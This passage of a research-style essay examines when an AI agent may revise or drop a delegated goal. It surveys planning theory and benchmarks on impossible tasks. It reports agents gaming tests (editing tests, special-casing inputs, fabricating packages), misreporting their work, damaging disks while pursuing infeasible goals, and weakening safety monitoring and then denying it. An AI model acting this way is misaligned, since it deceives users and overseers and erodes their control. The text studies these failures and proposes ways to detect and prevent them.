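Höller and colleagues discuss several ways to enforce rules like the toll. The designer could write methods that are safe to restart from any situation, or the program that calls the planner could add whatever is missing, such as an extra payment. They prefer to have the repair system enforce the rules, because then the designer does not have to foresee every situation in which a plan might break. They apply the same standard whether the system repairs the old plan or makes a new one. But enforcement can be slow, because even deciding whether the methods could have produced a given sequence of actions is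 NP-complete.

Their standard can also reject a correct plan when the methods themselves are wrong. If the only method adds the sales figures before converting them, a plan that converts first doesn't count as a repaired plan, even though it is the one the finance team needs. The revised plan then has to be compared with the original request instead of the methods. An orchestrator built on a language model usually has no fixed methods, so its revised plans normally have to be compared with the request too.

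A task can also permit a lesser result. In *HTN Acting* (de Silva, 2018), a Mars rover has to send soil data to a lander and, if possible, deliver the soil sample too. The rover can drive to the lander and hand over both or, when its battery is low, send the data by radio and risk losing the sample later. Using the radio gives a worse result but doesn't change the goal, because the designer wrote "if possible" into the task. The finance team could likewise ask for audited figures if they are available by Friday and clearly marked drafts otherwise.

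### When an agent may drop a goal

An agent can't be expected to pursue every goal forever. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out conditions under which an agent can give one up. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the idea with slight changes. An agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if three things are true:

- It believes that p does not hold yet.
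- It wants p to hold at some point.
- It will go on wanting this until it believes that p holds, that p will never hold, or that q is false.

The agent can therefore stop pursuing a goal when it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies, but not just because the goal is difficult. The reason is often a higher-level goal. For example, the subagent for region C is looking for a sales figure because the orchestrator needs it for a table. If the finance team cancels the table, the subagent can stop.

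These conditions depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. In the tests by Zaidins and colleagues, IPYHOPPER reported no repair for some plans that SHOPFIXER repaired. An agent that mistakes a failed search for proof that a goal is impossible will drop goals it could have achieved.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe three strengths of commitment.

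| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or it no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal |

Single-minded commitment is close to a persistent goal, but the two differ when an agent is unsure whether it can succeed. After two timeouts, the subagent for region C may not know whether it can still get the figure. A single-minded agent could then give up, because it no longer believes success is possible. An agent with a persistent goal would have to continue until it believed success was impossible, which is safer when someone else is relying on the result.

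Open-minded commitment offers the finance team little protection, because the orchestrator could drop the requirement for audited accounts just because they were no longer among its goals. That may be reasonable for a person's private plans, but it is a poor rule for work done for someone else.

Rao and Georgeff also point out that an agent's commitment to its ends can differ from its commitment to its means. They are particularly interested in an agent that is free to change its ends but won't reconsider the means it has chosen. Delegated work calls for something closer to the opposite, an agent that keeps the end but is willing to change the means.

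### The duty to tell the others

None of these conditions requires an agent to tell anyone that it has dropped a goal. Joint intention theory, which Levesque and colleagues developed for agents that share a goal, adds that requirement.

They illustrate the problem with two drivers, A and B. A agrees to lead B until B knows the way home. If each has only a private intention to do this, A may realise that he doesn't know where B lives, conclude that the goal is impossible and speed away, and nothing in the agreement prevents this. The convoy can also fail when neither driver gives up. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may think A has abandoned the plan. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may think B now knows the way.

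One driver can learn something the other doesn't know, and must then stop pursuing a goal that the pair is still supposed to share. Treating the pair as a single agent that drops the goal when both believe it is finished therefore doesn't help. The agreement also can't end whenever the drivers stop being sure of each other, because any doubt would then be enough to end it.

Levesque and colleagues instead require each member to have a "weak goal", which means that the member is either still pursuing the shared goal or has privately concluded that it is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this known to the others. A member who reaches that conclusion can stop working on the shared goal, but the commitment ends only when all the members know.

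This duty lets the others rely on silence. If B has heard nothing, B can keep following A without repeatedly checking that A still knows the way. An orchestrator that silently revises its goal takes advantage of that trust. When it decides it can't get an audited figure and uses a draft without saying so, the finance team reasonably assumes that the original request still stands.

Levesque and colleagues extend the point to contracts. Each side must do what the contract requires and be prepared to show the other that it has done so. An orchestrator that includes the source of each figure in the sales table meets this standard.

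For simplicity, the theory assumes that an agent never changes its mind once it thinks a goal is impossible, and that its messages always get through. Neither assumption is safe for a subagent that has seen two timeouts. The subagent should report what it observed, so that the orchestrator can reconsider if the archive comes back.

### STEAM

Tambe put the theory into practice in STEAM, a set of general teamwork rules described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). Tambe's earlier teams of simulated helicopter pilots, built for military training, relied on coordination plans written for particular situations and failed when something unexpected happened. In one exercise, the commander broke off an attack and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

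Under STEAM, a pilot can end a team task only by updating the team's shared beliefs, usually by sending a message. A pilot that spots enemy tanks on the route broadcasts that the current flight plan is over and why, rather than swerving away alone. It includes the tanks' position and direction so that the others can plan a way around them.

STEAM also records how a task depends on its members. For example, scouting ahead requires both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them. If the only scout crashes, the rest can infer that the task has failed as it stands and look for a replacement. A pilot who takes over the role announces it. If nobody can take over, the team declares a complete failure and goes home. Repairing the plan and abandoning the mission are both team tasks, so no pilot should do either without the others knowing.

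Almost all of the earlier teamwork failures disappeared in Tambe's benchmark runs. STEAM changed how the pilots communicated, monitored each other, and assigned roles, so this result alone doesn't show how much the announcements contributed.

### Planners with explicit rules about goals

The planner that Rizzo and colleagues built for their simulated rescue boat has explicit conditions for dropping a goal. Each goal has a deadline, a test for whether it has succeeded, and a test for whether it has become unachievable. The agent applies these tests to the current state of the world when an event may have affected the goal, so it can detect that a goal has been achieved early by luck. Its designer can also inspect the rule that allowed it to give up.

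For region C, the success test might be that the table contains a figure from the audited accounts. The goal might count as unachievable once neither archive nor the auditors can supply that figure by Friday. Two timeouts at the main archive would not be enough. But somebody has to write such tests in advance, and they may leave out a case.

The same researchers measured the effect of losing messages about dropped goals. In a second simulation, two aircraft had to survey 15 areas by set deadlines, and wind could delay the slower one. An aircraft that could not survey an area in time dropped it and tried to inform a central controller, which could assign the area to the other aircraft. As the researchers made these messages less likely to arrive, the controller reassigned fewer areas and the aircraft surveyed less ground.

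*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies agents that may depart from a user's orders. Each agent has built-in directives, such as never entering a danger zone, that take priority over the user's orders. Before each action, the planner checks whether the current or next state would break a directive. If so, a "nonadaptive" agent stops and waits for a new command, while an "adaptive" agent looks for another way to carry out the order.

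In one test, five simulated drones each had a destination on a map with moving danger zones. Drones that ignored the directives reached an average of two to three destinations and broke the rule four to six times per run. The nonadaptive and adaptive drones never broke it. The nonadaptive drones reached 2 to 2.5 destinations, while the adaptive ones reached 4 to 4.5 because they could go around the zones.

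Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call both types of agent rebellious, but a detour to the same destination is an ordinary repair unless the user also specified the route. The adaptive agent changes the goal only when it gives up an order altogether. This happens in their second test, a game in which a cowardly character has to collect gold but gives up if a monster is standing on the gold.

The character has authority for this because the game's designer gave it a directive to avoid monsters, but it has no way to explain itself. Mirsky and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents that disobey should explain why, have a defensible reason and let the user overrule them. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues end their paper with these three requirements, which they leave for future work.

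### Whose goal it is

Whether a change counts as a repair also depends on which level of the hierarchy makes it. Suppose the orchestrator tells a subagent to copy region C's figure from the main archive. For the orchestrator, the main archive is only a means of getting the figure, but for the subagent it is part of the goal. If the subagent switches to the second archive without asking, it has changed its goal, even though the orchestrator could have made the same switch as a repair.

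This can matter because the orchestrator may have information that the subagent lacks, such as that the second archive is being corrected that day. If either archive is acceptable, the orchestrator can state that in the subagent's prompt.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes lower-level goals as serving higher ones, and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control therefore depends on whose goals are considered and at what level. The finance team doesn't choose the archive, but it loses nothing it cares about as long as it gets audited figures. If the orchestrator drops that requirement without telling the team, the team no longer controls what it asked for.

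Whoever set a requirement has the authority to change it, and that is usually the agent or person one level up. In the PORCHESTRA system, for example, a subagent can ask the orchestrator to change its goal. The orchestrator can repair its own plan by changing the subagent's goal.

But some requirements come from above the orchestrator. The finance team asked for audited accounts, so the orchestrator can't give a subagent permission to use a draft. It has to pass the request on to the team. If it approves the draft without telling them, the orchestrator has silently revised the goal, just as the subagent would have by using the draft without asking.

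### A test for revised plans

None of these works offers a complete test for telling a legitimate repair from a change of goal. The following test is assembled from them, and no experiment has yet shown how well it works as a whole:

1. **Task:** Does the whole run, including the steps already taken, still carry out the original task and meet all its constraints?
2. **Authority:** Was the agent entitled to make this change?
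3. **Evidence:** Do the execution reports support the reason for it?
4. **Disclosure:** Can whoever set the goal find out what changed?

A change to a plan is a repair or a replan if it leaves the task and its constraints intact. The agent still needs the authority to make the change and evidence to support it. If the change alters the task or a constraint, even slightly, it changes the goal. This can be legitimate, but whoever set the requirement has to agree to it based on accurate information.

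Here is the test applied to four revised plans for the sales table, after region C's main archive has timed out twice:

| Revised plan | Task intact | Authority | Evidence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the second archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the log |
| Ask the auditors for one file covering all three regions | Yes, if it arrives by Friday | Only with permission to give the auditors work | Yes | Yes |
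| Use a draft figure without marking it | No | No | No | No |
| Leave out region C, with a note that no audited accounts exist | No | No | No | Yes, but the note is unsupported |

Switching to the second archive is a legitimate repair. Asking the auditors keeps the same goal but may exceed the orchestrator's authority, because it uses other people's time. A repair can therefore be illegitimate even if it gives the finance team what it asked for.

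Using the unmarked draft silently changes the goal, and the team might then tell others that the whole table comes from audited accounts. The reports don't justify the change either, since the orchestrator hasn't tried the second archive.

The last plan discloses the gap but gives a reason that no report supports. If the team accepts the incomplete table, it will do so because of a false impression. A more accurate note would state that the main archive timed out twice, and someone on the team might then suggest the second archive.

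The test also allows an agent to correct a plan that was wrong from the start. If the orchestrator finds that it has added amounts in three currencies without converting them, it can convert the figures and add them again. This passes the test because the request is unchanged, the orchestrator chose the order of the steps itself, and the report of the run shows the mistake.

### Requirements nobody stated

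The hardest part of the test is deciding what the original task included. Chin and colleagues note that goals can be vague or unstated.

Suppose the orchestrator planned to convert all the figures at the average exchange rate for 2025. The service that supplies average rates fails after region B's conversion, so the orchestrator converts region C's figure at today's rate. The table still has three audited figures in euros and a total, as the team requested. But region C's figure is no longer comparable with the others, and the team would probably have objected to the change if consulted.

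The old plan can contain clues to such requirements. Höller and colleagues observe that designers may rely on properties that the methods guarantee, such as the toll payments, without stating them anywhere else. Similarly, the finance team may have seen that the plan used one exchange rate per currency for the whole year and felt no need to ask for it. Last year's table could be another clue.

An agent can't treat every feature of the old plan as a requirement, though, or it could never repair anything. The drone users in the R-HTN study expected their drones to take the shortest route, but few would want a drone to fly into a danger zone to do so. A workable rule is to ask whether the change affects something the user will receive or rely on. The exchange rate does, unlike the choice between two archives that hold the same accounts, so the orchestrator should at least mention it in the table.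 If the change would be hard to undo, the orchestrator should ask the user first.

This rule won't catch everything, because the agent may not realise that a difference matters. The household robot that proposed apples instead of lettuce for a salad, for example, couldn't know whether the person would mind. Disclosure helps because it lets the user spot a requirement the agent missed.

### How much to report

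One objection is that reporting every change defeats the purpose of delegating. If the finance team has to read about each timeout and retry, it might as well collect the figures itself.

Tambe faced the same problem, because messages between helicopters took time and could be risky near an enemy. STEAM therefore weighs the cost of a message against the cost of staying silent. A pilot reports that a task has ended only if

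τ × C_mt > C_c

Here τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_mt is the cost to the team if they carry on without knowing, and C_c is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots don't announce that they have passed a landmark, since everyone can see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them, because a misunderstanding could be disastrous.

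Tambe compared this selective team with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" team that rarely did. The cautious team completed its attack missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the selective team. Its simulation couldn't run in real time with more than six helicopters. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because one pilot didn't send a message that the others needed.

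On a transport mission, the reckless team did well with only one or two messages. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late, that team acted inappropriately, while the selective team coped. Sending so few messages may work as long as everything goes to plan, but by definition that is not the case when an agent is repairing a plan.

The same calculation works for the sales table. Suppose the finance team takes two minutes to read a message, and there is a 90% chance that it doesn't already know about a change. If learning too late about an unaudited figure would cause 600 minutes of rework, the expected loss from not reporting it is 540 minutes, so the orchestrator should report it. If not knowing about the second archive would cause one minute of confusion, the expected loss is 0.9 minutes, so a line in the log is enough.

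STEAM's way of estimating τ, the probability that teammates don't already know about a problem, doesn't carry over easily to language-model agents. Its pilots assume that helicopters flying together can see the same things. A subagent works in its own context, so the orchestrator knows almost nothing about a problem unless the subagent reports it, and τ is usually close to 1. The decision to report then depends almost entirely on how much harm not reporting could do.

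STEAM's designers also supplied the costs in advance, whereas an orchestrator would often have to estimate them. An agent that doesn't understand why the audit matters will underestimate the harm in hiding that it was dropped. It is safer for the finance team to decide beforehand which changes need its permission, which need only a note in the table and which can stay in the log. Dropping the audit or missing Friday's deadline would need permission, using a different exchange rate would need a note, and switching between equivalent archives could stay in the log.

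An agent that isn't sure a goal is out of reach can still give an early warning. STEAM has a separate message for reporting a threat to the task without declaring the task over. After the second timeout, the subagent for region C could warn that the audited figure may be late. The orchestrator would then have time to try the second archive, and would need to tell the finance team about the possible delay only if that failed too.

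## What to do when no repair keeps the goal

Suppose that on Thursday both of region C's archives are down, and the auditors can't send a file before Monday. The orchestrator can find no plan that delivers audited sales for all three regions by Friday. It could respond in five ways:

- keep trying the archives
- invent a figure for region C
- quietly meet an easier goal, for example by using a draft figure without marking it
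- stop and report the problem
- propose a changed goal, such as delivering the table on Monday, and wait for the finance team to approve it

Inventing a figure and hiding a draft both fail the test for a legitimate repair, because the team doesn't find out what changed. Further attempts are reasonable for a while, but they use up time the team could spend making other arrangements. In experiments with impossible tasks, language-model agents often chose one of these three responses even when they could easily stop and report.

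### How agents respond to unreachable goals

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on office, web and desktop tasks and froze some runs at the point where the agent could see that its goal was unreachable. One task was to sort a list by a nonexistent column called "Company eye". The agent could always report the problem, message the user or stop. The researchers gave 13 models the same frozen situations and had another model, o4-mini, judge the next action each one chose.

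In 35% to 65% of these actions, depending on the model, the agent treated the goal as reachable. The benchmark gives full marks for reporting the problem and half marks for continuing to look, so the other two columns below follow from its average scores.

| Model | Treated the goal as reachable | Kept looking | Reported the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% |
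| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 2% |

These shares are approximate. The judge agreed with people on about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark, and some situations were too long for DeepSeek-reasoner to process. The test also stopped after one action, so a model that continued investigating might have reported the problem a step later.

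Some agents made up a workaround. One based on GPT-4o selected the column "Company" instead of "Company eye". Others skipped the impossible part. An agent that had to order six laptops with a particular configuration set the quantity and went to place the order without the configuration. Its written reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed the omission, so an agent can meet an easier goal without deciding to or saying so.

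Persistence can do damage over many steps. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) let nine models control a simulated desktop for up to 15 steps per task. Of the 90 tasks, 30 had contradictory or infeasible goals, such as protecting confidential files by giving every user full access to them. The models pursued these goals in 87.4% of cases on average, ranging from 70.0% for Claude Opus 4 to 96.6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They carried them out in only 28.9%, mainly because nearly half of the tasks were impossible to complete.

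One task required a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. After failing with the graphical tool, agents tried terminal commands, which sometimes damaged the disk so badly that the machine no longer started. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the request was unrealistic but continued because the user had asked for it.

Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks until the tasks reliably provoked this behaviour, so the rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Telling the models to pause before each step and consider feasibility and safety lowered the rate of blind pursuit across all 90 tasks from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Other models improved less.

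### Which obstacles agents notice

Agents recognize some kinds of impossibility much more often than others. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 100 solvable tasks and made each one impossible in four ways. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to recognize that no plan would work and refuse.

| What made the task impossible | Average refusal rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
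|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 72% | 60% | 80% |
| An image or video the model could not see | 47% | 11% | 89% |
| A missing tool | 36% | 2% | 75% |
| Missing information | 33% | 6% | 65% |

A model can detect a contradiction from the request alone, but it has to work out what it needs before it can detect that something is missing. Models that did well on one kind of problem didn't always do well on another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest refusal rate for missing information and the lowest for missing images and videos.

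Newer models also have trouble with missing tools. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95% were impossible. Before starting each task, the models had to judge whether it was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

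When one model planned and another executed, the pair wrongly continued on only 2.6% to 19.6% of impossible tasks. Changing the planner mattered more than changing the executor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner notices missing capabilities because it has to list the ones a task needs before either model uses a tool. An orchestrator is well placed to make this check before it assigns subtasks. However, because the rate covers only impossible tasks, a planner that refused every task would score 0%.

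A correct answer doesn't prove that an agent could do the task. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 answers that were marked correct even though the necessary tools were missing. In 91, the model answered without calling any of the required tools, possibly because it had memorized the answers from public datasets.

### Broken constraints and replaced goals

An agent that can't succeed within the rules may break a constraint to reach the goal, or it may replace the goal with another one. If the orchestrator used an auditor's password without permission to get region C's audited figure, it would break a constraint, but the table would contain the right number. If it made up a number to pass a check for empty cells, it would replace the goal of reporting sales with the goal of passing the check. Access controls can prevent the unauthorized login, but somebody has to compare the result with the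 original request to catch the invented number.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, use a score that keeps the two apart. For a run of L actions,

J = C × P₁ × P₂ × … × P_L

C is 1 if the agent reaches the requested goal, or correctly finds that it can't do so safely, and 0 otherwise. Each P is 1 if that action obeys the organization's policies and 0 if it doesn't. If C is 1 but any P is 0, the agent achieved the goal by breaking a rule. If C is 0 and every P is 1, the agent obeyed the rules but missed the goal. It may have failed and said so, or it may have substituted a different goal, and someone has to read its report to find out which.

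In Gao and colleagues' system, a program checks each action against the policies before the action runs, so a model's reasoning can't override a rule. The check can still be wrong if its information is outdated, so the system also records the environment's state and the hidden side effects of earlier actions.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents replace their goal. They told the models to follow the written specification in existing programming tasks, but altered the tests to contradict it. Any program that passed the altered tests therefore violated the specification.

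GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on real software repositories when the researchers changed one test's expected result, and 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one changed result. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions prohibited. Others wrote programs that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Those programs left the tests unchanged but did not do what the specification required.

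More feedback made the problem slightly worse. Across all the models, allowing several submissions raised success on normal repository tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the pass rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. An orchestrator that keeps sending a subagent back until a check passes may get a result that passes the check without achieving the goal.

### Drifting towards a different goal

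A goal can also shift while an agent is improving a plan that could have succeeded. In *AstroAgentBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five agent systems two hours for each of 35 space-mission planning problems. They name "silent goal drift during optimization" as one way agents that understood a task still produced poor plans.

They did not count drift separately. The closest figure is that 16 of the 175 runs (9.1%) ended with a plan that passed every feasibility check but scored zero, though not all of these necessarily involved drift. In some, an agent using MiniMax M2.7 submitted a communications plan that broke no rules but served no users. The agent stopped because the plan was feasible, even though the goal was to provide a service.

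In another run, an agent designed a group of satellites that observed its targets as often as required. It then tried to use fewer satellites, and the file it submitted no longer met the observation requirement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor handling of the final file under a time limit, but the result was the same as if the agent had dropped the requirement. Successful agents kept the best plan that had passed the checks until they had verified a better one. An orchestrator improving a working plan should do the same, and compare each new version with the original request.

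### Whether agents disclose the change

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents that were asked to set up software so that its tests would pass. The software needed a package that the agents could not legitimately get, for example because it was on a company server they could not reach. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests. With ordinary instructions, both Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna got the tests to pass in all 16 of their runs.

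In earlier trials, two existing set-up systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, mostly recorded such runs as successes. A user relying on those results would not have learned about the fake package. Some agents also described this change of goal as part of the job. One acknowledged a rule against writing substitutes, then called its fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter judged the runs by whether the tests passed, not by the explanation each agent wrote at the end. Its results therefore show how often agents made a substitute, but not how often they admitted doing so.

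*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring disclosure. It sorts 339 unfaithful claims from 258 cases into 11 types, and separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond it. Records showing that region C's figure came from a draft would contradict an orchestrator's claim that all three sales figures were audited. If nobody had recorded where the figure came from, the claim would go beyond the evidence. Because the study's collection contains only unfaithful claims, it can't show how often agents report honestly. Zhu and colleagues counted unsupported claims after tool failures, but mostly in single-step tasks.

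OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026. In one case, the agent then falsely denied doing so.

Researchers could test disclosure directly by giving agents a task with one requirement they can't meet. They would first record whether the final result violates the requirement, then have people who haven't seen that record check whether the agent's report admits a violation. This would show how often agents drop the requirement and, when they do, how often they say so.

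### Giving agents a way to stop

Agents are more likely to stop when their instructions describe the situation they are in. On short problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test lowered how often it passed the tests from 92% to 1%. On repository tasks, stricter instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues also let models end the run by flagging the task for a person, the rate on those tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

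Matter tested rules and reporting tools separately and together. The table shows how many of 16 runs on impossible set-up tasks ended with passing tests.

| What the agent was given | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy, with a rule against substitute packages | 14 | 3 |
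| That policy and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and explain, and not to write substitutes | 3 | 0 |
| That instruction and a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. The rule had to name the forbidden substitute, and Qwen also needed a definite way to finish. With the direct instruction alone, Qwen avoided faking the package in 13 runs, but in all 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When the tool ended the run, 15 of Qwen's 16 runs finished with a report. The samples are small, so some of the differences between the best arrangements could be due to chance.

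The surrounding system can undo these measures. When Matter added the best arrangement to Repo2Run and had the agent report problems through a written command, all 16 impossible runs still ended with passing tests. Making the report a tool call reduced the number to 13. It fell to zero only when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which heavily emphasized passing tests.

For region C, the orchestrator's prompt should therefore state that a draft figure is not an acceptable substitute for an audited one. It should also let the subagent end the subtask by reporting that it has no audited figure, and count that report as a valid result.

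### Two classical ways to make the change explicit

Classical planning offers a way to find what blocks a goal. In *Coming Up With Good Excuses* (2010), Göbelbecker and colleagues take a task with no solution and look for a change to the starting situation that would make it solvable. They call such a change an excuse. It may not alter the facts that the goal is about, which rules out trivial excuses such as "the table would be finished if it were already finished."

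A planner can search for an excuse by using extra actions that change the starting facts before the real plan begins. Each extra action carries a penalty, so minimizing the total penalty selects the least penalized change. For the sales table, the result might be "a plan would exist if the second archive were online by Friday morning". The finance team may know someone who can restart the archive, and then it wouldn't have to give up anything.

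An excuse depends on the planner's knowledge. If no method mentions that region C's own finance office holds a copy of the audited accounts, the planner will attribute the failure to the archives and miss an easier solution. This is another reason to show the excuse to a person. An excuse also only describes a change that would help, so it doesn't give the agent permission to make that change.

If nobody can remove the obstacle, the planner can choose which goals to satisfy. Smith described this as over-subscription planning in 2004. The user divides the request into requirements that every plan must meet and optional goals that each have a value. The planner then looks for the plan π with the greatest net benefit:

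B(π) = (total value of the optional goals that π achieves) − (cost of π)

*Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) shows how an ordinary planner can choose which goals to give up. Each optional goal gets two extra actions. "Collect" has zero cost and can run only if the plan has achieved the goal. "Forgo" has a cost equal to the goal's value and can run only if the plan has not achieved it. Every plan must include one of the two for each optional goal, so the plan with the lowest total cost also has the greatest net benefit.

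Suppose instead that the auditors could meet Friday's deadline by working overnight for €800, and that the finance team values having region C's figure on time at €500. Forgoing the figure is cheaper, so the plan will contain the step "forgo region C's figure". Anyone who reads the plan can then see the omission. The team could also make "no unaudited figures" a requirement that no saving could override.

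The values have to come from the finance team, because an orchestrator that sets them itself could give any requirement a value low enough to justify dropping it. The team may find it hard to assign a value to each part of its request, but it can usually rank a few options, such as a late table, an incomplete one and one with a marked draft.

### The cost of stopping too early

An agent that gives up on a feasible task also fails the user. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates feasibility, which depends on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent.

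Repeated failures are evidence that a task is impossible, but they prove little by themselves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that region C's archive has closed for good, and that otherwise each hourly attempt has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. After k failed attempts, the probability that the archive has closed is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ)

This is 33% after one failure, 50% after two and 89% after five. Five failures within a minute would be much weaker evidence, because one short outage could explain them all. A notice from the archive's owner would be stronger evidence than any number of further attempts.

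Even a fairly accurate agent can often be wrong when it reports that a subtask is impossible. Suppose 5% of subtasks are impossible, and the agent recognizes 90% of those but also gives up on 5% of the feasible ones. Out of 1,000 subtasks, it would correctly report 45 as impossible and wrongly report about 48. It makes sense to have a second agent check these reports, and it can skip the other 907 or so subtasks.

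In the tests so far, models have rarely stopped too soon. In 300 cases from Sun and colleagues where a tool failed but a substitute was available, no model refused more than 2% of the time. None of Matter's agents reported a problem on a repository that they could set up properly, although its documentation explained how to report one. Matter also cites Gomez's study of eight models, in which a policy and a reporting tool together lowered cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% without detectably reducing task completion. When agents in that study reported a fault in a task, their diagnosis was right 99.4% of the time.

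These results may not hold if developers start rewarding agents for stopping. An agent that gets full credit for reporting an impossible task could learn to report any hard task as impossible. Gao and colleagues give credit only when the report is correct, and their system reviews failed runs for signs that the agent gave up too soon.

Agents also stop early by declaring success. Matter describes DeployBench, a software set-up benchmark in which 102 of 181 failures happened because agents considered the work complete after checks that didn't fully test it. A stopping procedure should therefore require evidence both when an agent claims it has reached the goal and when it claims the goal can't be reached.

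### When to stop and when to ask

The limits should be set before work starts, because an agent that sets them during a failing run can always allow itself one more attempt. For the sales table, the orchestrator might allow three attempts per archive, spaced an hour apart, and one complete new plan. HTN-Orchestrate similarly rebuilt its plan at most once per question. The orchestrator also needs a deadline for raising the problem that leaves the finance team time to respond. If the table is due on Friday, noon on Thursday is a sensible deadline, even if some attempts remain.

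When the orchestrator reaches a limit, it can go through these steps:

1. Compare the current plan and results with the original request, and list every requirement they don't meet.
2. For each one, record whether the evidence shows that it is impossible, whether the search merely failed, or whether the agent lacks permission for the remaining options.
3. Have another agent look for a solution to any requirement listed as impossible, without showing it the first agent's conclusion.
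4. Finish the parts of the task that don't depend on the problem, and save the results.
5. Work out what would have to change for the original goal to be achievable, and ask for that first.
6. Offer one or two changed goals, and don't adopt either until the person who set the requirement approves it.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* distinguishes tasks that lack something essential, tasks with conflicting or unclear requirements, and tasks with an obstacle that appears only during execution. An agent can often detect the first two kinds of problem before it starts work, so it should ask about them immediately. For a hidden obstacle, it should stop once it has decisive evidence that the obstacle exists.

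Agents may ask too few questions even when they are expected to ask. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), coding agents had to question a client about requirements missing from the initial request. Depending on the model, they had fully obtained an average of only 33.6% to 53.7% of those requirements when they ended the conversation. To avoid interrupting people too often, an orchestrator can combine several questions in one message and work on unaffected subtasks while it waits. It helps to ask early which requirement the team would give up first if it couldn't have everything.

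If nobody replies by the deadline, the original goal still stands. The orchestrator can deliver what it has as an incomplete result, but it shouldn't treat silence as approval for using the draft. Its message to the finance team might read:

"Here are the audited 2025 sales for regions A and B, in euros. The table is incomplete because I don't have an audited figure for region C, so the total covers only A and B. Both archives timed out on three attempts between 9:00 and 11:00 on Thursday, and I don't know whether they will be back by Friday. The auditors can send the accounts on Monday. If someone can restore either archive by Friday morning, I can still finish on time. Otherwise, would you prefer the full table on Monday, or a table on Friday with a draft figure for region C, marked as unaudited?"
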